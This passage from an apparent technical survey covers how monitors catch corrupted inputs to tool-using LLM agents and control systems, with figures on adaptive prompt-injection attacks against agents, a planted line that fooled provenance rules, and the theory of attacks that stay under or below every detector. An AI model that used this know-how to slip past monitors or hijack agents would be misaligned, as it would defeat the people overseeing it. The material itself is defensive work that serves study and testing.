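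Results should also include both error rates, missed attacks and false alarms, measured on the same settings. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied five general rules to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, chat and banking tasks. Each rule required some form of approval before a risky action, such as a payment. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks, but also 29.3% of harmless runs. In the banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. The recordings contained no approvals, so the rules flagged any payment, whether or not it was part of an attack.

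The number of harmless runs also matters, because it limits how precisely a test can measure the false-alarm rate. Kekatos and colleagues had 123, so the true rate could be anywhere from 22% to 38%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 harmless runs without a false alarm. The timing of each alarm is worth recording too, because an alarm that comes only at the final harmful call is useful if it can block the call, but not if it only notifies someone. In the AgentDojo runs, a rule fired before that call in 52% of successful attacks, and only at that call in another 18%.

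Tests on familiar tools tend to overstate performance, as they did for Yan and colleagues' scorer. To reduce this problem, the researchers kept closely related cases together, so that the scorer couldn't train on one version of a task and be tested on another, and set each threshold using only training data. Dubey's 120 later runs served a similar purpose for the fixed checks. A buyer could go further by testing with tools that the check's designers have never seen.

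The last requirement is an attacker who knows how the check works and can change tactics. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, describes attacks on an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. After a team developed new attacks for that model, the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks the team hadn't used while developing it. Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate across five harmful tasks, from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

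Defences, too, fail more often against adaptive attacks than against fixed ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared several defences on a small model, Qwen3-4B. For each defence, the researchers took the most successful attack from a fixed set and the most successful one that could learn from its failures. On average, the fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time and the adaptive ones 41.8%.

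An attacker can also target the evidence that a check relies on. Kekatos and colleagues tried stricter rules that checked where a value, such as the recipient of a payment, came from. One planted line of text defeated a simple version in at least 94% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. They fixed this by tying each value to the lookup that produced it, which added no false alarms. The equivalent test for a check on numbers is to let the attacker see the limit, because an attacker who knows that the refund can't exceed $90 will report $85 instead of $210.

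Checks on actions have had less testing of this kind. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) note that most published results for these checks come from fixed sets of attacks. Earlier defences that tried to recognise malicious text also did well on such sets, but attackers who adapted to them later broke twelve, most of them more than 90% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which compares each tool call with a set of permissions. Progent cut the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written specifically against it succeeded 2.6% of the time. They tested only one handwritten attack of this kind, on a small model, and left open whether an attacker who used the model's internal weights to optimise the wording would do better.

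## What no check on the same data can detect

A lower threshold, a CUSUM or a better model would have caught most of the missed false readings described so far, though with more false alarms. Other corruption leaves no sign in the data, so no existing or future check that uses only those data can detect it.

Take the tank with a floor area of 2 square metres, where the level starts at 1 metre and rises by 0.03 metres a minute. Suppose an attacker controls both the level sensor and the inlet meter. The meter reports an inflow of 0.04 cubic metres a minute instead of 0.10. That equals the outflow, so the model predicts a constant level. The level readings are too low by 0.03 metres after one minute, 0.06 after two, and so on. If *y*(*k*) is what the sensor would have reported at minute *k*, the one-step residual is

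[*y*(*k*) − 0.03*k*] − [*y*(*k*−1) − 0.03(*k*−1)] − 0 = *y*(*k*) − *y*(*k*−1) − 0.03.

This is the same residual as without the attack, including the noise. The observer and open-loop residuals are sums of one-step residuals, so they don't change either. After 100 minutes the tank holds 4 metres of liquid, but the sensor still reads about 1 metre. A tank really at 1 metre, with equal flows in and out, would produce the same data.

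A more sensitive test might find an error that an attacker keeps just below the threshold, but it could not find this kind of error. The false refund limit of $85 in the earlier example was also undetectable in this way.

### False measurements in a power grid

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that a standard check on electricity grids has this weakness. A control centre collects meter readings and uses them to estimate the state of the grid. In a common simplified model, the state is a list of voltage angles, which describe how far the alternating voltage at each point runs ahead of or behind a reference. With *m* readings in the column *z* and *n* unknown angles in *x*, the model is

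*z* = *Hx* + *e*.

The matrix *H* depends on the lines' connections and electrical properties, and *e* is the meter error. The control centre finds the estimate *x̂* that best fits the readings and raises an alarm if the length of the residual *z* − *Hx̂* exceeds a threshold.

Now suppose the false data added to the readings have the form *Hc*, where *c* is any list of errors in the angles. These are the changes that the meters would show if the angles really had shifted by *c*. The best estimate therefore shifts by exactly *c*, and the new residual is

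(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*.

The residual is the same as before, however large *c* is, so no choice of threshold makes any difference.

A grid of three stations joined in a triangle by identical lines illustrates the condition. Say 30 units of power flow from station 1 to station 2, 20 from 2 to 3, and 50 directly from 1 to 3. In the simplified model, each flow is proportional to the difference between the angles at its ends, so the first two flows must add up to the third. If one meter reads 10 too high, they no longer do, and the check can raise an alarm. If both meters on the lines from station 1 read 10 too high, the readings are still consistent, because 40 + 20 = 60. The control centre would then overestimate station 1's output by 20 units.

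Power engineers already had methods for handling several bad measurements at once, including errors that interact. But these methods used the same test of the residual's size to decide whether anything was wrong, so an attack of this form never triggered them.

Liu and colleagues also proved that an attacker who controls any set of more than *m* − *n* meters can always satisfy the condition. The triangle has three meters and two unknown angles, which leaves one consistency rule, so any two meters are enough to evade it. Real grids can be much more exposed than this guarantee implies, because most points connect to only a few others. In a simulated grid with 300 connection points and 1,122 meters, the guarantee requires control of more than 820 meters, but in most cases the attacker needed only 10 to give one chosen angle a chosen false value.

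### What a check over time adds

The grid check looks at each set of simultaneous readings separately. Suppose the tank has two level sensors, and an attacker adds the same random error to both readings, choosing a new error every minute. The sensors agree at any one moment, so a check on a single snapshot finds nothing. But over several minutes, the reported level jumps in ways the flows could not cause. To pass a check over time, false data must describe a possible state at every moment, and each state must be able to follow from the one before.

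A check on snapshots also misses interference with the process itself. If someone opens a drain, for example, the sensors correctly report the new level, so each snapshot is consistent. Only a check that compares the reported level with what it should have been can detect the loss.

Pasqualetti and colleagues, whose work on identification was described earlier, gave the exact condition for an attack to pass every check over time. They call an attack undetectable if the readings from the attacked run match, at every moment, the readings from a clean run that may have started in a different state. The definition doesn't depend on the design of the check. Any fixed procedure produces the same result from the same data, so it either misses the attack or raises a false alarm on the clean run.

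In a linear system, subtracting the clean run from the attacked one leaves a run in which every reading is zero although the state is not. Control engineers call such hidden motion zero dynamics. For the state-space model used earlier, an attacker who controls a given set of inputs has an undetectable attack if and only if some number *s*, nonzero column *x* and column *g* satisfy

(*sI* − *A*)*x* − *B*ₐ*g* = 0

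*Cx* + *D*ₐ*g* = 0.

Here *B*ₐ and *D*ₐ describe where the attacker can act on the process and on the sensors. The column *x* is the hidden difference in the state, *g* is what the attacker adds, and both are multiplied by *s* at each step. In words, the conditions are:

- The hidden difference obeys the system's laws of motion, once the attacker's influence on the process is included.
- At every sensor, the hidden difference either has no effect or the attacker's false data cancel the effect exactly.
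- The hidden difference isn't zero, so the readings match a state other than the true one.

For the tank, the equations are short enough to solve by hand. The table shows the answers, with exact instruments and no noise.

| Inputs the attacker controls | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|
| Inlet meter only | Nothing |
| Level sensor only | A constant offset, if it was there from the first reading |
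| Level sensor only, in a tank that loses a tenth of its height each minute | An offset that was there from the first reading and shrinks by a tenth each minute |
| Level sensor and inlet meter | Any false level, starting at any time |

The middle rows show why an earlier constant offset left a small permanent residual in the draining tank but not in the ordinary one. In the draining tank, a false offset stays hidden only if it shrinks as fast as real liquid would drain away, so such an attack is not much of a threat. In an unstable system, such as a pole balanced on a cart, a small difference grows on its own, so a hidden error can grow too.

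To keep a given difference hidden, the attacker must control one input for each equation of motion that the difference would break and each sensor that it would disturb. The theorem shows that the smallest such total, over all possible hidden differences, is the number of inputs that an undetectable attack requires. This number also limits how many corrupted inputs the defender can identify, as it did for sensors alone. If it is five, the defender can in principle identify any two corrupted inputs.

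### One trusted sensor, or one missing sensor

*Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2011) shows how much a check over time can improve on a check of snapshots, using a standard test grid with 14 connection points. A check of snapshots can miss an attack that changes only four measurements. A check over time can detect any attack on the measurements, even if the attacker controls all but one of them, provided that one is the angle of a generator's rotor or the voltage angle at a point in the grid.

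One trusted reading is enough because its history determines the state of the whole grid. The check can use that history to calculate what all the other meters should read, then compare those values with the actual readings. The tank's level sensor would be just as useful if the attacker couldn't change it, but trusted flow meters would not, because they determine only how the level changes.

The result assumes an exact model, no noise, and an attacker who changes measurements but not the grid itself. With real meters, an estimate of the entire grid from a single angle could be too uncertain to be of much use. Grid operators relied on snapshots partly because communication links were too slow for continuous measurements and good models of the grid's motion were hard to obtain. Better instruments and faster links have since reduced both problems.

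Attacks on the process can be undetectable even when every sensor reports correctly. Pasqualetti and colleagues modeled a power grid with three generators, in which an attacker could change the electrical load at two points. The check used measurements of the first generator's angle and frequency. The attack made the other two generators unstable, but the first one's readings stayed normal. Every route from the attacked points to the sensors passed through the same part of the grid, where the two disturbances could cancel.

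Sensor placement mattered more than the number of sensors. When a voltage angle measured elsewhere in the grid replaced the frequency measurement, each attacked point had a separate route to a sensor. If the check had the grid's state at the start of the attack, every attack was detectable for almost all values of the grid's parameters. Without it, some disturbances could still stay hidden, but the published solutions for *s* show that they would die away.

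Their third example combines false readings with physical interference. It uses a model of a town's water network with 119 pipes and seven pressure sensors. An attacker removes water from a reservoir, falsifies that reservoir's sensor and controls one pump so that the pressure elsewhere stays the same. The other six sensors work correctly, but their readings don't reveal the theft. A flow meter between the reservoir and the pump would show it, unless the attacker corrupted that meter too.

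### The limit when the environment is random

All these results concern readings that match exactly. Robots and game-playing agents usually act in partly random environments, where even two normal runs differ. A check must therefore test whether the observations come from the normal probability distribution or a different one. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) applies a limit from information theory that holds for every possible test.

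Let *P* be the distribution of everything the agent observes and does in normal operation, and *Q* the distribution under attack. Let *α* be the false-alarm rate and *β* the share of attacks that the test misses. Then

*α* ln(*α*/(1 − *β*)) + (1 − *α*) ln((1 − *α*)/*β*) ≤ KL(*P* ‖ *Q*).

The left side measures how differently the alarm behaves with and without the attack. The right side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, used earlier to measure a world model's surprise. Here it compares the entire distribution of normal data with the entire distribution of attacked data. Processing the data cannot make the alarm more informative than the data themselves.

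Solving the inequality for a false-alarm rate of 1% gives the highest detection rate that it allows.

| Divergence | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 13% |
| 1 | 65% |

If the checked data has the same distribution with and without an attack (zero divergence), a check's detection rate equals its false-alarm rate, so an alarm gives no information about whether an attack is under way. This limit applies even to a neural network trained on unlimited data, just as it does to a fixed threshold.

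The divergence is calculated over all the data available to the test, and it adds up over independent runs. An attack with a divergence of 0.01 is almost undetectable in a single run, but 100 such runs have a total divergence of 1, and a test that combines them might detect it. An attack that reproduces the normal distribution exactly has zero divergence in every run, so more data never help to detect it.

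Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate such an attack with an environment that has two possible states. The first occurs with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. The agent observes the state and chooses one of two actions, and the run ends with a reward. Suppose the right action earns 2 in the first state and 1/2 in the second, and the wrong one earns nothing. These rewards are illustrative, but they reproduce the average returns in the paper. Without an attack the agent always chooses correctly, so its average return is

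1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1.

An attacker who always reports the wrong state reduces the return to 0, but the agent can detect this attack by counting how often it observes the first state. It would observe that state in two thirds of runs instead of one third, or about 20 times in 30 runs instead of 10. Without an attack, a count of 20 or more would occur in only about one in 5,000 sets of 30 runs.

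A more careful attacker always lies about the first state but lies about the second only half the time. The runs then divide into three equal groups:

| Share of runs | True state | Observed state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | First | Second | 0 |
| 1/3 | Second | First | 0 |
| 1/3 | Second | Second | 1/2 |

The agent observes the first state in one third of runs and the second in two thirds, as it would without an attack. Yet every observation of the first state is false, and so are half of the observations of the second. The average return is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The return would have been 0 if the attacker had not needed to stay hidden, but the agent still loses five sixths of its normal return.

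### Tests on simulated robots and people

The same paper tested attacks on four standard control tasks: swinging a pendulum upright, balancing a pole on a cart, and moving each of two simulated figures, Hopper and HalfCheetah, forward. The detector scored each observation with a model trained on normal runs and added up the scores with a CUSUM set to give false alarms in 3% of normal runs.

The researchers tested three kinds of attack on all four tasks. An existing method, SA-MDP, was designed only to reduce the agent's return. A learned illusory attack was trained both to reduce the return and to keep the observations close to normal. The "perfect" illusory attack showed the agent a simulated run that began in a different but equally likely state and responded normally to its actions. The table gives the average return, followed by the share of runs in which the detector raised an alarm.

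| Task | No attack | SA-MDP | Learned illusory | Perfect illusory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| Pole on a cart | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (96%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

The perfect attack set off the alarm about as often as normal operation did, as the theory predicts. Under this attack, the agent lost almost all its return on the cart but kept about 70% of it on Hopper.

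The learned attack escaped this detector but may still be detectable. On HalfCheetah it caused no alarms, while normal runs caused them 3% of the time, so its observations can't have been distributed like normal ones. Their scores were probably unusually low, and a test that also looked for low scores might have caught them. The researchers had adjusted the attack to this detector's sensitivity, so its low detection rates are weak evidence of how it would do against another detector.

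They also showed short videos of the pendulum and the cart to ten university students who didn't know the purpose of the study. The students first saw a normal example and then judged whether each new video showed the same system. They marked 81% of the SA-MDP videos as different, but only 32% of the learned illusory ones and 34% of the normal ones.

With ten people, and margins of about 11 percentage points on the last two figures, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. The students were also poor detectors, calling a third of the normal videos suspicious. The cart videos were only ten frames long, which gave the students little to judge.

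### What the attacker must know and control

Undetectable attacks require more from an attacker than ordinary ones do. In the tank, for example, the attacker has to know the floor area. If the attacker thinks it is 2.1 square metres instead of 2, the reported level rises by about 0.0014 metres a minute while the false flows imply a constant level. The observer residual then settles about 0.007 metres, or two thirds of a standard deviation, above zero, and a CUSUM would usually detect this within 40 minutes.

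Power grids are harder to learn about. Liu and colleagues point out that maintenance and equipment failures often change the layout, and that normally only the control centre has the current version. Many of the meters are in guarded substations. The simplified model is also less accurate on large grids, which may limit the damage, and experienced operators may notice something odd.

But keeping the system as a whole secret doesn't always give much protection. The attacker on the water network needed to know only how the reservoir affects one pump, not the rest of the network or its initial state. The attacks on robots were learned by practicing against the trained agent in simulation, so a copy of the agent and a good simulator could replace much of the inside knowledge.

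Pasqualetti and colleagues show that an attack that is undetectable in a noiseless linear system stays undetectable with noise, because the noise adds equally to the attacked and clean runs. Noise can also hide other attacks whose effects resemble it.

A secret or an unpredictable action helps only if the attacker can't respond to it. For example, the agent could close the tank's inlet valve at a random moment. If the attacker is replaying an old recording, the reported level will keep rising and reveal the attack. But the perfect illusory attack takes the agent's latest action into account, so its false observations change as they should even when that action is unpredictable. For linear systems, Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that even a secret test signal leaves the set of undetectable attacks unchanged. The system's response to the signal adds to the readings, so an attacker who alters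 live readings can leave that response in place without knowing the signal. Signing a meter's readings with a secret key, however, can take that meter out of the attacker's control.

New information can expose a previously undetectable attack. A new sensor can do this only if it responds to the hidden difference and is outside the attacker's control. In the tank example, a second level sensor would show the rise missing from the first sensor's readings, unless the attacker controlled both. For the $85 refund, the carrier's record provided the missing information.

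Outcomes can also provide independent evidence. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the agent infers its rewards from the observations the attacker controls. If the agent in the two-state example received its true rewards by a separate route, it would notice something was wrong at the first reward of zero. Sometimes the outcome comes too late, as when a tank reveals its true level by overflowing. A float switch below the rim, with its own wiring, would detect the rising liquid before it spilled, although it can't measure the level at any other height.

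## Limiting the harm from corruption that stays below the threshold

An attacker who knows a check's threshold can keep every false reading just below it. Unlike the undetectable attacks in the last section, such an attack could also trigger a stricter test, but a test that is too strict raises so many false alarms that it becomes useless. The designer therefore also needs to know how much damage an attacker can do without raising an alarm, and how to reduce that damage.

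### Measuring undetected damage

*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) points out that if the attacker adapts to every threshold, the detection rate is zero at all of them, so it can't be used to compare checks. The paper instead proposes plotting, for each threshold, the average time between false alarms on the horizontal axis and the largest error an undetected attacker can cause per unit of time on the vertical axis. One check is better than another if it allows a smaller error at the same false alarm rate.

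The false-alarm figure comes from running the check on clean data and counting the alarms. The damage figure is the harm done by an attacker who knows the model, the test and the threshold, and at each step picks the most harmful false reading that raises no alarm. If the test judges each step separately, every false reading can deviate from the prediction by the full threshold. With a CUSUM, the attacker can use up the threshold only once, because the running total is then at its limit and each new reading can deviate only by the allowance.

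Real attackers usually lack full knowledge. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen et al., 2025) calls full knowledge a useful worst-case benchmark and notes that an attacker may have only partial knowledge or none.

### Hidden drift in the tank

Suppose the attacker controls the level sensor but not the flow meters in the tank whose level rises by 0.03 metres a minute. The one-step residual has a standard deviation of 0.014 metres so, ignoring noise, a three-sigma test lets the reported level drift from the true one by 3 × 0.014 = 0.042 metres a minute, or about 2.5 metres in an hour. If the tank starts at 1 metre, the true level an hour later is 2.8 metres, while the sensor reports about 0.3.

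A CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5 is much stricter. In 60 checks, the attacker can add at most 5 + 60 × 0.5 = 35 standard deviations, or about 0.5 metres.

A test can also look safer just because it raises more false alarms, so Murguia and Ruths set both tests to similar false-alarm rates before comparing them. With independent residuals, this CUSUM gives one false alarm in 465 checks and the three-sigma test gives one in 370. Widening the three-sigma limits to 3.07 standard deviations makes the rates equal and increases the hidden drift to 2.6 metres. This comparison still slightly understates the CUSUM's performance, because a reading that is too high raises one residual and lowers the next. Much of the noise therefore cancels in the running total, which makes false alarms rarer than one in 465.

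The choice of residual matters as much as the choice of test. The observer residual is a sum of one-step residuals in which older ones count less, so it retains some information about the past even when the test uses only the current residual. The table gives the largest error that an attacker could hide for an hour, again assuming no noise.

| Residual | Three-sigma test | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | 2.5 m | 0.5 m |
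| Observer with a gain of 0.2 | 0.4 m | 0.13 m |

The attacker can reach 0.13 metres only by saving most of the deviation for the final minute. If the attacker used up the CUSUM's threshold at the start, only about 0.08 metres of error would remain after an hour, because the observer adapts. Choosing the most harmful reading at each step, as in Urbina and colleagues' method, can therefore underestimate the worst case.

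None of these combinations stops the drift. With the CUSUM on the one-step residual, the hidden error keeps growing by about 0.4 metres an hour until someone measures the level another way.

### Tests on water systems and a simulated power grid

Urbina and colleagues applied their measure in three settings, starting with a room-sized water treatment plant built for experiments. In one stage, a pump adds acid to control the water's pH. They began with crude attacks, such as faking a high pH reading to keep the pump running and making the pump ignore commands to switch off. A CUSUM with a simple linear model detected these and several random attacks, so its detection rate would have been 100%.

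They then tried attacks designed to stay below the threshold. With a linear model, the attacker needed less than three minutes to bring the pH below 5, where the acid damages membranes and pipes. The most detailed nonlinear model delayed this to more than five minutes but did not prevent it.

A tank in another stage of the plant follows the same volume equation as the one in this example. The controller closes the inlet when the sensor reports 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres, so the attacker needs to hide an error of 0.3 metres. The researchers computed 20 undetected attacks lasting about 40 minutes each. The single-step test prevented an overflow only at thresholds so low that false alarms were very frequent, while the CUSUM prevented one with an average of 170 minutes between false alarms.

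That average is a rough estimate because it came from eight hours of clean operation, which would contain only about three false alarms. Urbina and colleagues consider this rate tolerable, but it means more than eight false alarms a day from a single tank.

The second setting was a working water utility in the United States with more than 100 controllers. The researchers couldn't attack the utility, so they recorded its network traffic and calculated what an attacker could have done. The CUSUM again allowed less damage than the single-step test. Predicting a signal from its own past and from a closely related signal reduced the damage further, as long as the attacker controlled only one of the two signals. The signals they chose had a correlation of 0.9996, so a more typical pair would probably help less.

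The third setting was a simulated power grid that should run at 60 hertz, where the attacker changed the commands to the equipment instead of the sensor readings. The attacker could do about a tenth as much damage when the model used the control commands as when it used only past outputs. The CUSUM did better than the single-step test except at extremely low thresholds, where false alarms came every two or three seconds on average. Even the longest time between false alarms in the comparison, about six minutes, is far too short for most operators.

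The CUSUM's advantage therefore appeared in all three settings, although most of the earlier work that Urbina and colleagues reviewed had used single-step tests.

### Hiding a secret signal in the agent's actions

An unpredictable action can expose replayed readings, because a recording doesn't respond to it. In physical watermarking, the action is a small random signal that the agent keeps adding to its commands.

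In *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues trace the defence to a 2009 paper by Mo and Sinopoli. A notice for CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar* at the University of California compares a replay attack to intruders playing back old security video. The attacker needs only a recording of the system in the same steady state, not a model of it.

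Suppose the agent is holding the tank's level constant by commanding an inflow equal to the outflow. Each minute it secretly tosses a coin and either adds 0.01 cubic metres to the inflow or subtracts it, which moves the level by 0.005 metres. The check includes this change in its prediction:

*r*(*k*) = *y*(*k*) − *y*(*k*−1) − *s*(*k*),

where *s*(*k*) is +0.005 or −0.005 metres. With live readings, the level really does move by *s*(*k*), so the residual contains only noise. A recording contains the level's response to old coin tosses, so the current *s*(*k*) stays in the residual with its sign reversed.

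The change is too small to see in a single residual, so the check reverses the sign of every residual for which *s*(*k*) was negative, then averages all the residuals. The average is close to zero for live readings and close to −0.005 metres for a recording. With noise of 0.014 metres per residual, that difference reaches three standard deviations of the average after about 72 minutes. Doubling the secret signal cuts the time to 18 minutes.

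A larger signal also makes the agent worse at its job. If uncorrected, the smaller changes typically push the level about 0.04 metres off target in an hour, and the larger ones 0.08 metres. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* describes the same trade-off for linear systems in general. In a simulated four-tank system, Weerakkody and colleagues used a watermark that increased a combined measure of control error and effort by 30%. During a replay attack, the average test statistic rose above the alarm threshold only with the watermark.

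One way to disturb the machine less is to use a strong watermark only when there is reason for suspicion. Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues (2025), in *DynaMark*, trained a program to do this for machine tools. It keeps the watermark weak during normal operation and strengthens it when the readings begin to look inconsistent. In tests on an emulated industrial controller, a simulated mechanical system and a real motor, it detected replays faster and caused less disturbance than the watermarking methods they compared it with. The method needs a simulator built from normal data and has to be tuned for each process.

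A watermark's effects are harder to calculate for robots and other nonlinear systems. Engineers can calculate exactly how much a watermark improves detection and reduces performance in a linear system, but *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) notes that these methods don't extend easily to nonlinear ones.

### Attackers that a watermark misses

The signal has to remain secret, because an attacker who can read the agent's commands and has a model of the system can simulate the correct response. A weak random number generator can also expose it. Weerakkody and colleagues describe how an insider could estimate past signals from the system's records, work out the generator's settings and predict every later signal. They recommend a cryptographically secure generator.

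A watermark also fails against an attacker who adds an error to live readings, as the last section explained. The slow drift in the tank is such an attack. Satchidanandan and Kumar's *Secure Control of Networked Cyber-Physical Systems* describes a random signal that stops a malicious sensor from adding any significant distortion undetected. The result is for a linear system with one input and one output. Weerakkody and colleagues call such guarantees asymptotic, meaning that they hold as the amount of data grows without limit, but a tank can overflow in an hour or two.

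To counter attackers who know the model, Weerakkody and colleagues suggest attaching a small device whose behaviour depends on the system's true state and keeps changing according to a secret key. An attacker who falsifies the main readings must then also falsify the device's readings to match, which is hard without the key. In their simulation of the four tanks, an attacker who knew the key's effects could change the water levels substantially without raising an alarm, but the check easily detected an attacker who knew only the statistical pattern of those effects. The second attacker did not try to learn the device's behaviour from its readings, and the researchers had not yet built such a device.

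### Test inputs and planted records

An agent can also choose actions that help it find out what is wrong. Sheikhi and colleagues say this active diagnosis is most useful when noise hides a fault or the fault resembles an ordinary disturbance.

One example, described earlier, is closing the tank's valves to tell a meter error from a leak. The agent can also distinguish the two without stopping the flow. An inlet meter that reads 4.5% too high and a leak of 0.0045 cubic metres a minute both produce a residual of about −0.011 metres. If the agent doubles the inflow for a while, the meter's error doubles and the residual moves towards −0.022 metres, whereas a leak of constant size leaves it at −0.011. The test takes several minutes, during which the tank fills more than twice as fast.

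A good test for two faults in one tank is easy to find, but finding the best input for a larger system is usually a hard optimisation problem. Sheikhi and colleagues report exact solutions for only a few simple cases. The agent must also avoid inputs that are dangerous if one of the suspected faults is real.

A software agent can test a tool on a record whose correct contents it already knows. The online shop's operator could create a test order with a payment of $64.20 and an earlier refund of $10, then have the agent ask for the refundable amount at random times. If the tool counts payments twice, it will report $118.40 instead of $54.20, and the agent will discover the fault before it handles a customer's money.

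Planted records are good for finding faults that affect many records. If a fault corrupts 5% of orders at random, 20 planted orders have a 64% chance of including at least one corrupted order. They are no use against an attacker who changes only one customer's order. They also fail if the attacker can recognise them, so they should look like real orders and the agent should query them the same way. The operator then has to keep them out of the sales figures without labelling them where the attacker can see.

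To catch old data, the agent can write a new random number in the test order's notes and read it back, since a stale copy of the database can't contain that number. Weerakkody and colleagues compare watermarks to the same idea in cryptography, where a reply must include a fresh random number, called a nonce, to prove that it isn't a recording. But a tool can return the correct number and still report a false balance.

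### Limits on what one input can do

The designer can also reduce the damage without detecting the corruption, by limiting how far a single input can move the agent's actions. Suppose three level sensors read 4.0, 4.1 and 9.0 metres, and the last reading is false. If the agent uses the average, it will act on 5.7 metres, and an attacker can push that figure further by changing the false reading. The median is 4.1 metres, and no single sensor can move it outside the range of the other two.

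For an agent that issues refunds, the limit can be a dollar amount. The agent might pay up to $50 based on the refund tool's output alone and require an independent record for anything larger. Small errors can still add up. If a tool understates every refund by $5, as in the earlier $85 example, and the shop pays 200 refunds a day, customers lose $1,000 a day without any single payment looking wrong. Comparing the month's total postage fees with the carrier's bill would reveal the error.

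How a controller uses its inputs can also limit the damage. In Urbina and colleagues' simulated grid, a controller that responded only to the current error let the attacker keep the frequency far from 60 hertz. One that also responded to the sum of past errors kept correcting until the frequency returned to normal. Against that controller, the attacker could stay undetected only by reducing the attack to zero.

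This method, called integral control, didn't reduce the lasting damage from false sensor readings, because the controller then corrects towards the wrong value. The attacker could also cause a large error before the correction took effect, and a sudden frequency change of more than half a hertz can damage generators. Running many such controllers side by side can make a grid unstable.

### Safety margins for undetected errors

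An agent that can't rule out a hidden error can leave a safety margin for it. Suppose the tank is 5 metres tall and someone checks its level with a dipstick every hour. With a CUSUM on the one-step residual, the reported level can be up to 0.5 metres too low by the end of the hour, so the agent should close the inlet when the sensor reports 4.5 metres. With the three-sigma test, it would have to stop at a reported level of about 2.5 metres, leaving half the tank unused, but with the CUSUM on the observer residual it could continue to almost 4.9 metres. A real margin would also have to cover sensor noise and the time the valve takes to close.

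The margin depends on how long it has been since the last trusted measurement. If nobody uses the dipstick for four hours, the error can reach 1.8 metres without triggering the first CUSUM. The calculation assumes the flow meters are correct. If the attacker also controls the inlet meter, as in the last section, no margin is large enough.

In a larger plant, the margin changes with the operating conditions. *Grounds for Suspicion* (Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues, 2021) simulated a chemical reactor in which an attacker slowly lowered the reported liquid level. The controller kept adding liquid, and the reactor overflowed 34 hours after the attack began without triggering the chi-squared test. An alarm based on the reported distance to the danger level would also have failed, because the attacker had falsified that distance.

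One system calculates which states an undetected attack could cause over the next several steps, and issues a warning when a dangerous state becomes possible. In simulations of a standard chemical process, the warnings came well before an attack could cause damage. The system takes considerable work to set up for each plant, and it can issue warnings when there is no attack, because it checks only whether one could succeed undetected.

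## What the agent should do after an alarm

An alarm means that an input and the model don't match. The agent still has to decide whether to go ahead with its planned action.

### When to hold an action

The decision depends on the probability *p* that the input is corrupted, the loss *L* if the agent acts on a corrupted input, and the cost *D* of waiting while it investigates. The agent should hold the action when

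*p* × *L* > *D*.

In the earlier example of an agent making 10,000 tool calls a day, 0.94% of alarms were real. Suppose such an alarm goes off just before a payment, and a delay costs $2. For a $5,000 payment, the expected loss from going ahead is 0.0094 × 5,000 = $47, so the agent should hold it. For a $100 payment, the expected loss is $0.94, so it should pay. The break-even payment is about $213.

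This assumes that the agent will find the error while it waits. If it finds only half of all errors, waiting saves only half the expected loss, and the break-even point doubles to about $425.

The probability that an alarm is real also varies from one alarm to the next. An exact rule, such as the limit on a refund, rarely raises a false alarm. If half its alarms are real, the expected loss from the false report of $210 instead of $90 is half the $120 overpayment, or $60, and the agent should hold the refund. In the earlier example, the probability rose to 47% when a second, independent check also raised an alarm, which makes even the $100 payment worth holding. Attackers may also prefer large payments, and the average probability over all alarms would then understate the risk on the $5,000 payment.

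The designer has to decide in advance what "hold" means for each action. The agent can hold a payment by doing nothing, but doing nothing while a tank is filling leaves the inlet open.

The agent then has several ways to investigate or carry on:

| Response | When it fits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Read again | The fault may be brief | A lasting fault gives the same value |
| Consult an independent source | The loss is large and there is time | Both sources may share a cause |
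| Drop the suspect input | Other inputs cover the same fact | Fewer inputs remain to catch the next fault |
| Act on the model's prediction | The gap is short | The error grows unseen |
| Roll back | The agent can undo its recent steps | The rerun may meet the same false input |
| Ask a person | The decision can wait | The person may be slow or overloaded |
| Stop safely | No trustworthy input remains | Stopping may do harm too |

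Researchers have studied these responses much less than detection. A 2024 survey by Lu, Zhang and colleagues, *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems*, found only 30 relevant papers from the previous ten years. One system in the survey extends the hold-or-act rule to more options. It estimates the attacker's probable route, then picks the set of responses with the lowest total cost.

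### Reading again

A second reading helps if the fault comes and goes. If a poor connection garbles one reply in 1,000 at random, it will garble two in a row only once in a million. But a stuck gauge or a false database record will give the same wrong value again, and an attacker who controls a tool can make it do the same, so a matching second reading is weak evidence that the first was true. If the second reading differs when nothing should have changed, at least one of them is wrong.

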